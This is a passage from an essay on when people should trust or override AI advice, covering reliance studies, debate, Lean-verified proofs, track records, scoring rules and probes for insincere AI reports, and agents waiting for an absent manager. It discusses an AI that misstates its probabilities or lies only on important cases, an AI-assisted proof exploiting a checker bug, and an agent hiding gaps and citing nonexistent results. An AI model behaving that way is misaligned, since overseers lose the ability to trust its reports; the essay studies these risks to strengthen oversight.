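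The AI made 3.75 recommendations per patient. On tests and prescriptions, these were about as likely to move the worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of them, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that helped. The AI's advice improved when Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the physician had noted. This closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians', so missing information was only part of the problem.

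If the migration AI were right in only half of its disagreements with the manager, warning her would gain almost nothing over silently obeying her, even if she responded as well as the Kenyan officers did. She would reject enough bad advice to decide better than the AI would, but accept enough of it to cancel out the benefit of the good advice.

The Kenyan and Nigerian studies used different staff and prompts, so AI Consult may well give better advice than the Nigerian system did. Even so, graders who have seen only what the AI saw may misjudge how often it is right.

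### Ignoring good advice and following bad advice

Doctors can miss most of the benefit of an AI's knowledge by ignoring it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

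People can also make mistakes by following an AI's advice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside what they thought were an AI's suggestions. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A 30% error rate is high for a product in use, so these figures show how people respond to an error rather than how often errors mislead them in practice.

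Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians diagnosed written cases with the help of a language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, they had all completed 20 hours of training on how such models work and how to spot their errors. Half saw correct suggestions, and the other half saw suggestions with errors planted in three of the six cases. The first group's accuracy was 84.9% and the second group's was 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. Both groups had an AI, so we can't tell from the trial whether physicians with a faulty AI did worse than they would have alone.

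A more specific warning may work better than general training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased AI's mistakes when classifying fictitious tissue samples.

Harmful advice can also go unnoticed because it recommends no change. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024, when Penda's officers had to press a button to consult the AI. The AI gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and at least some of it appeared in the final notes for 58% of those visits. When the officer's first notes posed a risk to the patient, the AI's advice led to a full or partial correction only 22% of the time.

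Part of the gap between 58% and 22% may come from officers' reluctance to change their plans rather than a preference for bad advice. When the reviewers looked again at the most serious cases, they found that the AI had often endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes when it should have objected. An officer could follow that advice by doing nothing, while following good advice usually meant changing the plan.

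### Learning from results, and saying "I don't know"

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians treating fictitious patients would notice an AI's mistakes once they saw the results. In the first of two experiments, an AI labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a drug and 30 as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The 105 physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

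Participants gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, the difference between the two recovery rates.

The physicians were almost exactly right about the patients the AI had told them to expect little from. They were wrong about the others, possibly because they followed the label so closely. On average, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little idea how many would have recovered without treatment. Their rating of 69.5 is close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realize that either.

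An AI's advice can also make people less likely to decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose a language model that nearly always got these wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76.

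People did slightly better when they gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one. They consulted the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still rarely declined to answer. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared unasked, as a warning about a migration would.

For the manager, saying "I don't know" would mean postponing until somebody has tested the doubtful dates. She may not think of that if the AI sounds certain either way. These experiments used confident answers to trivia, so an AI that gives a 40% estimate and lists what it hasn't checked might do less damage.

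Outside the laboratory, some people willingly let an AI decide for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might end up with distorted beliefs, or with judgments and actions that weren't really their own. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users had Claude write entire personal messages and apparently sent them unchanged. Users also tended to rate conversations with this risk more highly. The analysis can't show what these people would have decided alone, but it suggests that designers shouldn't rely on users to complain when an AI is making their decisions for them.

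### What it costs to disagree

The manager is free to reject the AI's warning, but doing so may be costly for her personally. Suppose the warning moves her from 5% to 15%. Going ahead is still worth 10 − 40 × 0.15 = 4 to the company. But if the data are then corrupted, there will be a written record that the AI warned her and she went ahead anyway. If she counts the damage to her career as a further loss of 60, going ahead is worth

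10 − (40 + 60) × 0.15 = −5

to her. Her personal break-even probability has dropped from 25% to 10%. She will postpone, and nobody will blame her for the sound migration that didn't happen.

Doctors face the legal version of this problem. Courts in malpractice cases consider whether the doctor acted as a reasonable colleague would have, and an ignored alert is useful evidence for the patient. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, doctors who accepted its advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended something unusual, rejecting it and giving standard care did not similarly reduce that risk.

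Following the AI isn't always safe either. Vinas and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act calls for people to oversee AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare, and to validate or reject its output. A doctor who accepts a wrong recommendation may have to explain why they didn't catch it.

Fear of blame raises s and f together, because the manager postpones more often whether or not the warning is right. An organization that sees her heeding more warnings might conclude that the AI is working well, when she has only become more cautious. This pressure doesn't always determine what people do. Penda attached no incentives or enforcement to the AI's advice, and its officers ignored almost a quarter of red alerts completely.

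Paperwork can discourage people from disagreeing with an AI. In the Nigerian study, workers reported an AI error in only 0.5% of visits, although more than half agreed in exit interviews that the AI made errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that workers reported so few errors because each report required a written explanation. A designer who wants the manager to record why she overrode a warning should make recording the reason as quick as accepting the warning. The manager's employer should judge her decision by what she knew at the time, including any information the AI didn't have.

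### What an evaluator should measure

Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether advice improves decisions. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, studied the same early version of AI Consult as the safety review did. Its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, and 99.5% of officers' ratings were positive. During part of that period, the safety reviewers found harmful advice in 7.8% of the visits they examined. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because officers chose which responses to rate and the reviewers looked only at the longest type of response. But Penda could hardly have learned of a problem from ratings like these.

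How often people agree with the AI can be just as misleading. Suppose two managers each receive 100 warnings, 60 right and 40 wrong, and each heeds 60 of them.

| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Right warnings heeded | 48 of 60 (s = 80%) | 36 of 60 (s = 60%) |
| Wrong warnings heeded | 12 of 40 (f = 30%) | 24 of 40 (f = 60%) |
| Warnings heeded overall | 60% | 60% |
| Gain over silent obedience, per warning | 1.92 | 0.24 |

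Manager B would do better to let the AI cancel all 100 migrations, which would gain 0.4 per warning. Only the two separate rates show this, so the evaluator has to report underreliance (1 − s) and overreliance (f) separately, each with the number of cases it is based on.

To calculate them, the evaluator needs to know what the manager would have done without the warning. The AI can ask for her estimate before warning her, or the evaluator can compare her with managers who received no warnings, as the Kenyan trial did with its officers. The no-warning group also shows whether the AI improves decisions at all, which Qazi and colleagues couldn't tell because both of their groups had an AI.

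The evaluator also needs to find out who was right without relying on the AI's own notes. This is easier for database migrations than for medicine. When the manager postpones a migration, her team can run it that night on a copy of the database and see whether the dates stay intact. That would give her evidence of what happens when nobody follows the advice, which the physicians in the drug experiment rarely collected.

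f is the hardest rate to measure, because a good AI is seldom wrong. Estimating it to within about ten percentage points takes roughly ninety wrong warnings. The Kenyan panel found 42 in every 1,000 alerts, and at that rate an evaluator would have to review more than two thousand alerts. Planting wrong warnings is much faster, and it is safe if the manager is working on practice migrations. She may be more suspicious in an exercise than on an ordinary evening, so the evaluator should mix the planted warnings with real ones and keep them about as rare as the AI's own mistakes.

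## What to do when the human cannot evaluate the AI's reasoning

Even if an AI discloses everything it knows, the manager may learn nothing because she can't follow its reasoning. She might then postpone whenever it warns her, or ignore every warning. In both cases s equals f, so giving her the final say doesn't improve the decision.

Some people settle into agreeing with the AI. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models users who keep accepting an AI's answers as long as enough of them turn out well. This can suit each user and still erode the standards they all depend on, because fewer and fewer people check the answers.

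The AI's reasoning may be too long for the manager to evaluate. In June 2026, an OpenAI model finished a mathematical proof of 1.2 million lines, which nobody will read from start to finish. Mistakes are also harder to find in a long argument. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to bridge gaps in a proof with plausible filler. The reasoning may also be too specialised, in which case the manager can at least ask a specialist. Or there may be no argument to read. If the AI gives a 40% estimate because tonight's databases resemble others that went wrong, in ways that neither it nor anyone else can put into words, a specialist can't follow the reasoning either.

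### Results that can be checked without being understood

Some claims are hard to establish but easy to check. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns solids with flat faces in any number of dimensions. On a cube, for example, you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. According to *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026), the conjecture was that a single polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions limits how many edges you need to get between any two corners of any such solid. Researchers cared because the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under a set of limits, moves along the edges of such a solid.

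In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, writes that she hasn't looked at the proof. She believes the result because it comes with a certificate from Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A human or AI writing a Lean proof states a theorem in code, then lists the steps. After each step the compiler works out what is still unproved, and it accepts the proof once nothing is left. Anyone who skips a step has to mark the gap with the word "sorry", which readers can search for.

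The certificate covers only the theorem as the code states it, not whether that theorem answers the question somebody cares about. Suppose a delivery company plans its routes with the simplex method, hears about the disproof and wonders whether to replace its software. The company can keep it, because the disproof only rules out a simplex method that is always fast and visits only exact corners. Huiberts explains that working software doesn't keep to exact corners, since it uses tricks such as shifting the limits slightly. She and her colleagues had already proved that a version with shifted limits runs in polynomial time. The smallest solid in the disproof also has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an AI she asked.

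Somebody therefore has to read the statement, even if nobody reads the proof. The Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026) describes how Buzzard does this. In July 2026, a colleague sent him twelve AI-written pages that answered a 60-year-old question in algebraic geometry. He refused to read them and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. After scanning the file for code that might damage his computer, he checked that the theorem used only definitions from Lean's standard library, that it matched his colleague's claim, and that it compiled. These checks took him less than five minutes. Someone who didn't know the subject could have checked only that it compiled.

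Experts also get statements wrong. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a Google DeepMind agent on 353 open problems that others had translated into Lean, and it solved nine. For two of the nine, the agent first proved a version with the wrong notion of density and had to solve the problem again after a correction. On a problem from another list, it found a solution for real-valued functions, but the mathematician who posed the problem had meant complex-valued ones. For a set of conjectures about number sequences, which an AI had translated, Tsoukalas and colleagues required the agent to show that the Lean definition produced the correct first few terms before trying to prove anything.

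The checker can also have faults. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes how Ramana Kumar published a complete Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, in July 2026. He produced it with AI assistance, and it passed only because it exploited a bug in the part of Lean that verifies proofs. The developers released a fix within an hour of the bug report. The release note from Lean (2026) recommends that anyone guarding against malicious proofs also update a second, independent checker, because Kumar showed that one file could exploit separate bugs in both. The Hirsch disproof appeared almost four months after the fix, but an AI that gains from a false certificate still has a reason to look for another bug.

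Checking one proof in Lean doesn't verify a different proof of the same result. In early December 2026, OpenAI released two proofs that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about four-dimensional spheres, is false. Only one has a Lean version. The other builds on methods that Morrison helped invent, and in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026), Morrison jokes that without a Lean proof it may be nonsense. The Lean-checked proof is enough to show that the conjecture is false, but a mathematician who wants to reuse the second argument still has to check it. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) marks results that have a Lean version and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

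Nobody can state tonight's migration as a theorem, but the manager can ask for a trial run on a copy of the database. Suppose the trial never raises a false alarm and catches a fraction d of the scripts that would corrupt the data. If it finds a corrupted record, she and the AI both know that the script is bad. If it finds none, the AI's 40% falls to

0.4(1 − d) / (0.4(1 − d) + 0.6),

which is below the break-even 25% whenever d is more than one half. With d at 90%, the AI's estimate falls to about 6%. So a trial that catches more than half of bad scripts settles the disagreement whichever way it comes out, and neither side has to follow the other's reasoning.

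The trial has to include the doubtful dates, which the three earlier rehearsals may have missed. The manager can use the same safeguard as in the number sequences by planting a record she knows is corrupt and checking whether the trial finds it. The trial won't give her an explanation, though. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, a mathematician regretted that one can check an AI's counterexample to another conjecture but not "tell a story" about it. Similarly, a corrupted record is enough for the manager to decide what to do tonight, but she may learn little from it about next month's migration.

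### Splitting the claim into parts

When no single test can settle a claim, people may still be able to check it in pieces. In May 2026, ChatGPT disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points. The disproof relied on a theorem of number theory whose proof takes over a hundred pages. According to the Xena Project post, a company called Logical Intelligence took less than a week to prove in Lean that the conjecture is false if the theorem is true. Number theorists already trusted the theorem, so this proof checked the new part of the argument. The 1.2-million-line proof, which also covers the theorem, came a month later.

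The AI's 40% can be divided in a similar way. Each probability below assumes that the rows above it are true.

| Part of the claim | AI's probability | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody repaired the script this afternoon | 67% | the colleague who might have |
| The old database contains dates in the doubtful format | 95% | anyone who can run a search |
| The script misreads them | 90% | a programmer, using one record |
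| Nothing later in the process catches the error | 70% | whoever maintains the new database |

Multiplying these figures gives a risk of about 40%. The manager needs four answers, which may come from four people, but she doesn't have to understand how scripts read dates. She can also see which answers would change her decision. If the first three figures are right, the last would have to be under about 44% to bring the risk below 25%.

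A bad split leaves all the difficulty in one part. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that in failed attempts, their agent often moved the core of a problem into a single unproved step that slightly reworded the original claim. Instructing it not to didn't help. It also justified some steps by citing supposedly established results that didn't exist. Lean marks such gaps automatically, but an explanation in English doesn't. If one row of the table had read "the two databases are incompatible", the manager would still have faced a claim she couldn't evaluate.

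The agent could also split problems well. When a specialised prover failed on one step of a problem open since 1996, the agent broke that step into simpler ones, and the prover solved them all.

There is less evidence on how people judge a claim that has been broken into parts. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to split a sentence into its factual claims, search the web for evidence on each, and rate them. People then judged whether the whole sentence was accurate, with different groups seeing different parts of the AI's work. On the sentences the AI was least sure about, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations were more accurate than unaided people when the AI's verdict, which they did not see, was right (79% against 71%). They did no worse than unaided people when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning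 and verdict on each claim were 86% accurate when the AI was right, but did worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

The experiment didn't test splitting by itself, because people always saw the list of claims alongside the AI's reasoning about them. It suggests that the AI should send the four questions about the migration with the evidence but without its own probabilities, which it can compare with the answers afterwards. The benefit may not last, because once the checkers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

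### Letting two AIs argue in front of her

The manager may not notice that a part is missing or that a quotation is misleading, but another AI might. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which is right. The judge doesn't have to reconstruct the whole argument, because each AI has an incentive to point out the weakest step in the other's case. The method relies on false arguments being harder to defend than to refute.

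*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) tested whether AI debate helps people judge claims about COVID-19. Participants gave an answer, went through three rounds of argument in which they could ask questions, and answered again. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for a side chosen at random, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

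The results also show how people respond when, like the manager, they hear an objection to something they already believe. The figures below are for participants who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19. The debate row is calculated from the published shares of people who changed their answers.

| | Switched when the objection was right (s) | Switched when it was wrong (f) |
|---|---|---|
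| Single adviser who disagreed | 78% | 61% |
| Debate | 43% | 13% |

Debate made these people much harder to mislead but also harder to correct. With the migration's payoffs and an AI that is right in half of its disagreements, debate is worth about 0.8 more than silent obedience, and the single adviser is worth about 0.1 less than silent obedience. But if the AI is right in more than about 65% of disagreements, the single adviser is better than debate, because under debate the manager loses more by resisting good objections than she gains by resisting bad ones. Among participants who were sceptical of the consensus, the two formats did about equally well.

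In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than four in ten answers wrong. A single adviser again produced no gain. Because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, part of the rise could come from people who simply became unsure.

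People can filter out some of those errors. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate experiments and kept only the judgments people held with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 46% to 65%, though letting people discuss the debate first didn't help. The manager could ask three colleagues to read the exchange and send her their verdicts separately.

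She should be more careful about giving the job to a cheaper AI. In the same study, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Most of the other models gained little or nothing. Weak judges can benefit when debate is part of an AI's training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a deliberately weakened judge with one extra round of rebuttal was nearly as accurate as a normal judge without the extra round. However, one debater, Bob, could easily sway the weakened judge.

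A single adviser who argues for a random side is also a weak baseline. Most people will be dealing with an AI that is usually right, and they could just agree with it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that their AI was usually but not always correct. Reading the AI's arguments for both answers made people more accurate when it was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched the AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were false. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, and found that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI didn't. They expect that advantage to shrink as AI improves. A one-round debate in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study neither helped nor hurt, though the checkers may have ignored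 it.

Debate also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between the debaters and the judge grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four ways to oversee a stronger AI. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen system grew stronger. One known danger is the *obfuscated argument*, a long chain of reasoning with a mistake that neither debater can locate, so the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't show the judge why. If the debaters are copies of the same model, they may also share a blind spot and both miss the point that matters.

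### The AI's record on similar questions

If the AI's 40% comes from a pattern that nobody can describe, two AIs have little to argue about. The manager can still decide how seriously to take this prediction by checking whether the AI's past predictions came true.

Let m be the probability she gives to the warning carrying no information, meaning that the AI would have issued it whether or not the data were at risk. In that case she should stay at 5%. Otherwise, suppose she would accept the AI's 40%. Her estimate is then

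0.40(1 − m) + 0.05m = 0.40 − 0.35m,

and going ahead is worth 10 − 40(0.40 − 0.35m) = −6 + 14m. She should postpone only if m is below 3/7, or about 43%. So she can have serious doubts about the AI and still have good reason to wait.

She can use the AI's track record to estimate m instead of guessing. Suppose the AI has issued similar 40% warnings before, and her team tested each of those migrations on a copy. If the warnings are informative, 40% of the migrations should have failed, compared with 5% if the warnings are uninformative. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that the warnings are informative by 0.40/0.05 = 8, and each clean run multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. The table starts from an m of 50%.

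| Results after earlier 40% warnings | m | Value of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 50% | +1.0 |
| 2 clean | 71% | +4.0 |
| 1 failure, 2 clean | 24% | −2.7 |
| 2 failures, 3 clean | 6% | −5.2 |

Three results are enough to reverse her decision because a failure would be very unlikely if the warnings were uninformative. This assumes that the earlier warnings came from the same AI doing the same kind of work. With a new version of the model or a different kind of database, those results would be weaker evidence, and her view would move partway back to where it started.

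An AI's overall record can be a poor guide to a particular case. In the fact-checking study, the AI was right about 87.7% of all sentences, but only 60.5% of the 280 it was least sure about. Groups of unaided people, deciding by vote, did better on those 280, at 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore let the AI decide the sentences it was confident about and people decide the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the people also saw the AI's evidence. A migration agent could likewise report its record separately for confident and doubtful predictions.

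Disagreements are another special group. Suppose the AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the manager 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The AI is the one who is right with probability

(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 68%.

An AI that is right 95% of the time may be right far less often when it contradicts someone who knows the subject. If that person were as accurate as the AI, the AI would be right in only half of their disagreements.

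### Does an expert's word replace one's own reasons?

Suppose the record is excellent. Philosophers disagree about what the manager should then do with her own reasons for thinking the migration is safe. Linda Zagzebski has argued that an authority's judgment should replace them, a view known as *preemptionism*. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) concludes that preemptionism shouldn't apply to AI.

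The main argument for preemptionism concerns track records. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of its disagreements with the manager. If she always sides with it, she will be right 80% of the time. If she sides with herself in one disagreement out of five, without being able to tell when the AI is wrong, she will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Giving her own opinion some weight lowers her accuracy here, even though it may feel modest and sensible.

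Lange objects that even a superior authority can lack a reason that the layperson has, and that an AI's success may lead people to assume it has already considered everything. People may also find it hard to notice when an AI has gone wrong, because it doesn't hesitate or show doubt as a human expert might. If it returns only a verdict, someone who gives up their own reasons gets none in exchange. Lange therefore defends a *total evidence* view, on which the AI's output is a weighty reason to consider alongside one's own. In practice, a user should defer to a reliable AI unless one of four things is true:

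- The question lies outside the area where the AI has proved itself.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

This view is closer to preemptionism than it first appears, because deference is its default. The dispute is over whether people can recognise the exceptions. A manager who thinks every migration is a special case will do no better than the one who overrode the AI at random. But a manager who knows that a colleague repaired the script this afternoon has a decisive reason of the fourth kind. The AI had put the chance of a repair at only one in three. If she replaced her reasons with its 40%, she would miss out on a sound migration worth 10.

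Her 5% is different, because the AI may have started from the same figure before it looked at the date fields. If so, averaging 5% and 40% would count her team's past migrations twice. She should let the AI's judgment replace only the reasons it has already used. To do that, she has to know what it used, so even an AI that can't explain its conclusion should list the information it started from. The formula with m avoids double counting, because she falls back on 5% only to the extent that she doubts the warning is worth anything.

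Total trust would justify letting the AI's estimate replace hers on every question, but a good record on migrations supports replacement only for migrations.

### Whether the AI reports what it believes

Some of the methods above still work when the AI is insincere, such as when it believes 40% but reports 80%. A trial on a copy works whatever the AI's motives, as long as somebody else runs it. A long record also exposes habitual exaggeration, since only about 40% of the migrations that the AI gave an 80% chance of failing will fail. The manager can correct for that without knowing whether the AI was lying or mistaken.

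Developers can use such records to give an AI an incentive to report its beliefs honestly. One common scoring rule penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for corruption and 0 for none. If an AI believes the chance of corruption is 40% and reports 40%, its expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If it reports 80% instead, its expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.2² + 0.6 × 0.8² = 0.40. Whatever the AI believes, reporting that belief gives the lowest expected penalty. But this works only if the AI puts its score ahead of tonight's decision, and an AI trying to prevent corruption may accept a worse score to do so.

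Such an AI could be honest about a hundred minor migrations and still lie about an important one. The manager can make lying harder by asking in several ways. She could have a separate copy of the AI estimate the risk without telling it that the estimate will inform a decision. She could also ask which of several imaginary databases it would migrate with the same script. For a database where corruption would cost only 10, the break-even probability is 50%, so an AI that puts the risk of corruption at 40% should recommend going ahead, and one that puts it at 80% should not. Conflicting answers would reveal a problem. Matching answers would rule out a careless lie, but the AI could still be lying consistently.

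Researchers are also trying to read beliefs from a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. In one approach, they record this activity while the model processes statements known to be true or false, then train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe then classifies a new statement, such as "the risk is 80%", as false, that is some evidence that the model doesn't believe it. Other tools translate internal activity into readable text, which may reveal a consideration that the AI left out of its report.

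None of these tools can yet confirm that a particular disclosure is sincere. A probe may have learned to detect something that accompanies truth in its training examples, such as how often people repeat a statement, rather than truth itself. A probe trained on clear truths and falsehoods may not distinguish a claim the AI considers 40% likely from one it considers 80% likely. A translation of the AI's internal activity can be wrong, and usually nobody has an independent account of the AI's beliefs to check it against. An AI can also sincerely report a 40% estimate that is badly mistaken.

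Even a good probe would raise many false alarms if most disclosures are sincere. Suppose 20 disclosures in every 1,000 are insincere, and a probe catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the sincere ones. It would flag 18 insincere disclosures and 49 sincere ones, so almost three quarters of the flagged disclosures would be sincere. The manager would do better to treat a flag as a reason to run the trial on a copy than to dismiss every flagged disclosure.

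## What to do when there is no time to ask

A trial run, a second opinion and the manager's answer all take time. If the AI finds the date fields while she is asleep, it has to decide how long to wait for her.

### How long to wait for a reply

Suppose each hour of delay costs 1, because two engineers are standing by. The manager will reply in h hours, and the warning will make her reverse her order with probability q. By the AI's beliefs, going ahead now is worth −6. Pausing to ask costs h and leaves a 1 − q chance that she says go anyway, so it is worth −h − 6(1 − q). That is better than −6 while

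h < 6q.

If q is 80%, the AI should wait for any reply that will take less than 4.8 hours. This condition has the same form as the interruption threshold, with the loss from waiting in place of the loss from interrupting her.

The inequality assumes the AI's estimate of 40% is correct, which a designer can't do. In the earlier case, the AI is right in half of its disagreements, and the manager heeds 70% of correct warnings and 30% of mistaken ones. Asking is then worth 1.9 − h and obeying in silence is worth 1, so waiting is worthwhile only if she replies within 54 minutes. An AI that trusted its own estimate would set q at 70% and keep the engineers standing by for up to 4.2 hours.

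The designer also has to decide what happens if she never replies. If the AI is right with probability r, going ahead is worth 8(1 − r) − 6r = 8 − 14r, and holding off is worth 0. The migration should run if r is below 4/7, or about 57%, and wait for another night if r is higher. The AI shouldn't make this choice itself, because given its beliefs, it would always do best to cancel without asking.

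In practice, nobody knows h exactly. If the manager usually answers within ten minutes and an hour has passed, she is probably asleep, so the rest of the wait is likely to be long. The AI should then call her deputy.

### When questions have a price

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave extend the off-switch game to many rounds and add a penalty for each question. People often misjudge long plans, so asking about one small step at a time is safer, but the number of questions then grows in proportion to the length of the job. They imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut itself off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. The robot would never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless.

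The best robot in this game takes some actions without asking, but it still shuts down when told to. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating such behaviour as nearly corrigible. A penalty for asking questions weakens the case for asking permission much more than the case for obeying an order to stop.

Obedience can also fail because the human has too few ways to reply. In a version with 100 rounds, she can only approve an action or order a shutdown. The robot proposes something worth −1, and she orders a shutdown. The robot correctly infers that this idea was bad, but it stays on because its next idea might be good. Giving her a third reply, "wait", removes the problem, because a shutdown order then means that she has no use for its other ideas either. The manager likewise needs separate ways to say "not tonight" and "stop working on this database". One widely used agent toolkit already lets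 people edit an action as well as approve or reject it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval systems.

### Five arrangements for an absent manager

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything, including whether to tell the human. A level 4 computer recommends one action, and a level 5 computer carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it acts unless the human stops it in time, and at level 7 it acts and must then tell the human. An AI that discloses a contrary belief and lets the human decide is at level 5. If nobody can answer, the designer must get approval in advance or use a higher level.

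| Arrangement | Level | What it protects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions agreed in advance | 5, with early approval | Her authority, since she decides before the rush | Something happens that she didn't foresee |
| Reversible pause | 7 for the pause, 5 for the job | Her chance to decide | The pause does damage, or outlasts the time available |
| Least irreversible action, then a report | 7 | Her ability to undo it | Undoing it proves harder than expected |
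| Veto period | 6 | Her power to stop the AI | She never sees the message |
| Full automatic authority in a narrow range | 7 or higher | Whatever any delay would destroy | False alarms, or people who rely on it too much |

For the migration, an advance instruction might read: "If you put the risk above 25% and can't reach me or my deputy within an hour, don't start." The 25% is her own break-even point, so she still decides how to weigh the stakes. But she wrote the instruction without knowing tonight's circumstances, and it would stop the migration even if it had to finish by morning.

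A pause delays the job less if the AI takes it just before the step that is hard to undo. Suppose copying the records takes three hours and harms nothing, and only the final switch to the new database is hard to undo. The AI can send its warning at the start, copy the records while it waits for a reply, and stop before the switch. A reply that takes four hours then delays the job by one hour instead of four.

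The AI may also be able to make the switch less dangerous. If it keeps the old database intact, the loss from corruption might be 5 instead of 30. Going ahead is then worth 10 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4 = 4 by the AI's estimate and 9.25 by the manager's, so both now favor going ahead. Any safeguard that brings the loss below 15 has this effect. But this safeguard weakens once customers start placing orders in the new database, because going back to the old one then means losing those orders.

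With a veto period, "I'll start at eleven unless you say no" and "I'll postpone at eleven unless you say go" lead to different actions only if she doesn't answer, so the designer should use the 57% figure to choose between them. Either way, the AI shouldn't treat her silence as evidence of what she wants, since she may not have seen the message.

### An AI that double-checks and makes promises

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an AI whose objective is to preserve people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The AI needn't know which goal anyone has. The paper derives the AI's likely behaviour in small mathematical models.

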